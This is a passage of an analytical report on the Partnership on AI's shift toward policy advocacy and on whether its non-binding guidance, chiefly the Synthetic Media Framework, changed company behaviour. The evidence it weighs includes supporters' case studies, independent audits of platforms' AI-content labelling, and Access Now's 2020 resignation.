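Parloff reported in 2016 that PAI's founders did not intend it to lobby governments. Two years later Lyons still called it "not a lobbying organization", but offered it to Congress as a source of research and advice. PAI's criminal justice report soon came to resemble advocacy, because it told legislators, some of whom had begun to require the tools it covered, what they should do before using them further.

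The 2021 plan made new public policies one of the intended outcomes. In 2023 PAI held its first policy forum, in New York, which led to a policy steering committee. It then took the discussion to the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2024 it published its first policy report, which recommended ways to make different policies work together (Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024*). In 2025 it set up a European steering committee and helped draft the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act.

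The EU code matters for the theory of change because developers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the Act, although signing it is voluntary. If PAI's ideas enter a text like this, a company has a legal reason to follow them whether or not it took part in the discussions. The last step of the chain could therefore help when voluntary adoption fails. It also gives companies a more self-interested reason to join PAI, since they can help shape guidance that may later affect their legal obligations.

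In 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. It had invited governments and other interested parties to apply to co-chair sessions. Finlay co-chaired the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister. According to the transcript of *Thematic discussion 3*, Finlay asked for a stronger base of independent evidence, more disclosure by AI companies, and a shared baseline against which the public could track progress. She also presented PAI's Hub to the delegates.

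In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) cited civil aviation as a precedent. Governments founded a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules with one global framework, and flying became far safer over the following decades. But airlines have to obey the safety rules that governments adopt, so the precedent supports binding rules for AI at least as well as it supports voluntary consensus.

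By September Finlay was asking outright for common rules. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), she and Bogantes Zamora argued that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also argued that someone should monitor and report incidents after release. They proposed that the UN build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks and create a trust fund so that poorer participants could attend.

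The September article is advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word, although PAI still describes itself as "not a trade group or advocacy organization" (Partnership on AI). PAI can defend that description in a narrow sense, because calling for international rules differs from pressing legislators to pass a particular bill. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora wrote the article as co-leads of the UN session and did not present its demands as the agreed position of PAI's partners. As with PATTERN, PAI's people took a firmer position under their own names than its partners had agreed on.

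## Whether non-binding guidance has changed company behaviour

A company that ignores PAI's guidance pays no fine, but it may still have reasons to follow it. Its executives may fear bad publicity or want to match competitors. If the company reports publicly on how it applied the guidance, critics can compare the report with the company's products. Governments can copy the guidance into their rules, and business customers can require a company to follow it before they buy.

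All of these pressures can fail. Bad publicity depends on someone outside the company noticing a lapse, and companies that match their competitors may all settle on doing very little. A company that reports on itself can choose flattering examples. The Partnership on AI lists five US government bodies that cited its work in 2024, but the citing documents include a research agenda and a development playbook, which place no duties on companies. Customers may even discourage companies from following guidance. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that companies selling image generators often want to let customers make pictures that show no sign of being AI-generated.

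### What the Synthetic Media Framework asks

The best test so far is PAI's guidance on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video generated or altered, usually with AI. PAI required its supporters to report how they used the guidance, and outsiders have since checked some of the same companies' products.

PAI launched the Synthetic Media Framework in February 2023, after a year of drafting with more than 50 organisations. One was WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. WITNESS's *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) says the group took part from the start so that the guidance would reflect threats to vulnerable communities around the world.

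Much of the Framework concerns disclosure. Direct disclosure is something a viewer can see or hear, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is a signal inside the file that software can read, such as an invisible watermark or metadata (information stored alongside the image). According to Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the main recommendations are:

- **Builders** of AI tools should publish a policy on acceptable uses, be open about what their tools can do, and "make best efforts" to put indirect disclosure into what the tools produce.
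- **Creators** should disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people understand the content. They should also explain how they got consent from the people shown.
- **Distributors**, such as social media platforms and broadcasters, should disclose synthetic content from users when they "confidently detect" it, and act promptly when they learn that they are spreading harmful material.

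Some of the wording is as soft as the tenets', but the recommendations are far more specific. Anyone can upload an AI-generated picture to a platform and see whether it is labelled.

Ten organisations backed the Framework at its launch: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the synthetic media companies Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among eight that joined later. Supporters agreed to take part in meetings and contribute a case study each year on applying the Framework. PAI said it would not audit or certify anyone.

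PAI named no penalty for failing to report. Two of its staff, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), wrote in *From Principles to Practices* that PAI could not strictly mandate the guidelines but could "enforce" the duty to provide case studies, though they did not explain how. All 18 supporters eventually submitted one, so the duty had some force without a penalty. The promise was for yearly case studies, but PAI's list contains only one from each supporter.

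### What the case studies showed

On its anniversary timeline, the Partnership on AI (PAI) counts 16 organisations that reported in 2024 on their "adoption" of the Framework. Twelve of them described their own products or editorial decisions. Of the other four, PAI itself wrote about deepfakes in elections, while Thorn (a child safety nonprofit), WITNESS and a group of Stanford researchers analysed problems in the field.

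The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so through the narrator and captions. CBC decided against using AI to hide a news source's identity, partly because audiences were not yet familiar with the technology. The cases are useful to other newsrooms facing the same choice, but because both decisions are compatible with the Framework, they are weak evidence that it changed what either broadcaster did.

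Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), the template for the first round of case studies, required supporters to say whether the Framework had improved any of their processes, procedures or policies. OpenAI (2024) named no such improvement in its reply. It said that writing the case had prompted a helpful "post-mortem exercise" on its recent decisions, and that the guidance for builders was "broadly instructive" but did not discuss downsides.

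OpenAI's case was about a classifier, a program it had built to recognise images made by its generator, DALL·E 3. In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unmodified images and more than 95% accurate after common edits such as cropping, but the public could not use it. OpenAI complained that the Framework gave no advice on whether to put accuracy before openness, or on who should have access to such a tool.

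The case also shows that OpenAI faced other pressures. It cited a voluntary commitment on marking AI content that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. One of its stated goals was to match or exceed what its industry partners had promised, which is a form of peer pressure. In 2024 OpenAI began adding metadata to DALL·E 3 images, as PAI recommends, but other companies were already adopting the same standard.

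TikTok introduced a switch that lets users mark their posts as AI-generated. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the company drew on the Framework's list of harmful uses and responded to its advice on disclosure. TikTok confirms the link in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, where it says it applied the Framework to its own policies. This is better evidence than PAI's word alone, though TikTok does not say which rule would otherwise have been different. TikTok has since become a sponsor of PAI (TikTok, 2025).

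Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledged that supporters had a lot of freedom over what to cover and in how much detail, although PAI pressed them for more. They also accepted that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation.

Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) summarises the effects of its guidance, based on a "limited sample" of 18 cases. It reports that a dating app got better at authenticating profiles, a newsroom "better grasped" how to fit AI risks into its standards, a social media platform could explain synthetic media to its audience, and a human rights group could better articulate how artists should get consent. Only the first is clearly a change in how a product works, and all four accounts rely on what the supporters told PAI.

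### Checking the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the platforms in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

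The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*:

| Platform | Owner | Does the owner support the Framework? | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Google | Yes | About 50% |
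| TikTok | TikTok | Yes | About a third |
| Instagram | Meta | Yes | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Pinterest, the only platform whose owner does not support the Framework, tied for first place. It had also been the most effective at labelling images in October, with 55%. This suggests that supporting the Framework did not make a large difference, but one non-supporter is too few for a proper comparison, and Pinterest may have followed norms that the supporters helped to establish. Indicator also did not measure labelling before 2023, so the audits cannot show how much worse the platforms might have been without PAI.

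Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. PAI's guidance might have contributed, but so might the embarrassing first audit and the upcoming labelling laws in California and the European Union.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitment to PAI. Under the Framework, distributors should disclose what they "confidently detect", so a platform that makes little effort to detect AI content could claim to have complied. Builders have similar leeway over which metadata they use. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, a widely used type of provenance metadata, to images from its AI tool, but *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news metadata standards body IPTC, explains that Meta uses a different type. That type also counts as indirect disclosure under the Framework, although LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to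 recognise some of the images.

Claire Leibowicz of PAI told Indicator that the first audit "proves we need rigorous verification", and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". PAI had ruled out auditing when it launched the Framework, so it had left such checks to others.

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the EU's rules on marking AI content took effect. They found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in four (8%). The study was not designed to test PAI's supporters, so it is better evidence of how far good practice had spread across the market than of PAI's influence on those supporters. The researchers also identified a self-interested reason for large developers to mark their output, which is that AI models can get worse when they train on AI-generated material. Some of the watermarking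 would therefore probably have happened without any guidance.

The EU rules add a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies that break them. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* reports that Meta signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content five days before the rules became binding. OpenAI also announced its support for the code. Both companies had already backed PAI's Framework with no legal deadline, so they did not need the threat of a fine to sign, but the fine makes it riskier to sign and then do little.

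Meta's labels also show how hard it is to isolate PAI's influence. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the invisible markers in its AI images were in line with PAI's best practices, according to Retail TouchPoints. Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content that May. But Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) attributes this change to a recommendation from the company's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, and to Meta's own policy work and talks with unnamed "external stakeholders", which may have included PAI. The Board's recommendation followed a public dispute over a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, and might have been enough by itself to prompt the change.

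### Other claims of influence

In its anniversary timeline, PAI claims influence over several other decisions. PAI says that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the partnership's recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of preparing and labelling data for AI systems. PAI's *2023 Annual Report* says that OpenAI committed to the same guidelines for the model the report calls "ChatGPT4" and later versions. PAI describes this commitment as a change in practice, which is premature because any change would come after the commitment.

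These claims matter because the guidelines concern people's working conditions, and following them could cost a company money. Neither the timeline nor the annual report specifies what DeepMind or OpenAI did differently. Evidence of new contract terms or higher pay would make the case much stronger. The companies could have written their own standards without PAI, but a ready-made one saves work and gives employees who want better conditions for data workers a standard to cite. PAI may well have led to changes in this area that a company would not have made alone.

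PAI reports that when Meta released the language model OPT-175B in 2022, it cited PAI's publication norms, which are advice on releasing AI research responsibly. The citation shows that someone at Meta knew of the norms and thought them worth mentioning. To show that the norms influenced the release, Meta would have to identify something it changed because of them, such as who could use the model.

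PAI's most ambitious claim is about the origin of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind Content Credentials. PAI says that its partners "envisioned" C2PA at a meeting in 2019 and that their conversations inspired its creation. In a statement published by the Partnership on AI (2024), Horvitz said the Framework supports adoption of the C2PA standard. This offers some support for a connection, but it concerns the standard's later spread rather than its origin, and Horvitz, as PAI's founding chair, was not an outsider.

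The account is plausible, since PAI brought together technology companies and news organisations that shared an interest in proving where images came from. That interest would probably have brought them together eventually without PAI, though PAI may have sped up the process.

Even a successful standard has limited effect if platforms do not use it. The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, on eight social platforms. None kept the credentials on the video or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication of its origin, according to the Post's article as reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

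### Access Now's resignation

The most direct criticism of PAI's influence came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a partner. It had joined hoping to help write evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. At the time, it already thought that ethical principles could be only a first step and needed to be backed by binding safeguards.

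Access Now said in its resignation letter that it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It had learned from its peers and valued the discussions, but saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. It also complained that the "lack of consensus and radically differing views" among partners had led to publications that were of no use to its priorities. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines and an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that PAI could not match these positions.

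Its judgement of the companies deserves some weight, because it had seen PAI from the inside. But it had been a member for only a year, and its letter gives no examples of companies refusing to change. A civil society group may also have trouble seeing changes inside a company. The complaint about consensus is easier to verify, because PAI had no public position on facial recognition.

PAI's partners probably could not have settled their disagreement over facial recognition by discussion. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all partners at the time, had led or supported bans on the technology, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers, as VentureBeat (2020) reported. The human rights tenet did not settle the matter, and PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

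In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a moratorium on selling facial recognition to the police. PAI had not asked for this, so the episode suggests that public anger can change a company's behaviour on an issue where its partners in a consensus body cannot.

WITNESS had a different experience, perhaps because of the subject it worked on. A human rights group and a technology company can both want labels on deepfakes and bargain over their design. They have much less to bargain over when the group wants a ban on facial recognition, because it wants the company to stop selling the product.

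Lyons, who was still PAI's executive director, responded to the resignation in an interview with VentureBeat. She said that changing industry practice takes a lot of time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making "incremental choices" as a result of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection competition that PAI had overseen. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies involved.

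Later events partly support her on timing. She hoped for results within about a year, and the first adoption by a named company on PAI's timeline, DeepMind's, came in 2022. In the Framework's case studies, companies described their own practices under their own names, which went further than she had been willing to go. But in March 2026, three years after the Framework's launch, Instagram was still labelling only about one AI image in seven. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for this low rate, because the technology for reading the labels already existed.

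Lyons also said that PAI decided case by case whether to take a position, based on where it could have the most impact. By that standard, facial recognition looks like a strong candidate, because two of the leading sellers had co-founded PAI and had seats on its board. PAI had been willing to criticise risk assessment tools in criminal justice, where it had less access to the sellers but less to lose. Staying neutral kept both sides talking, which has some value if the talks produce results.

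Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were later no longer on PAI's partner list, perhaps for unrelated reasons. But the ACLU remained, and one of its lawyers, Esha Bhandari, joined PAI's board in 2024.
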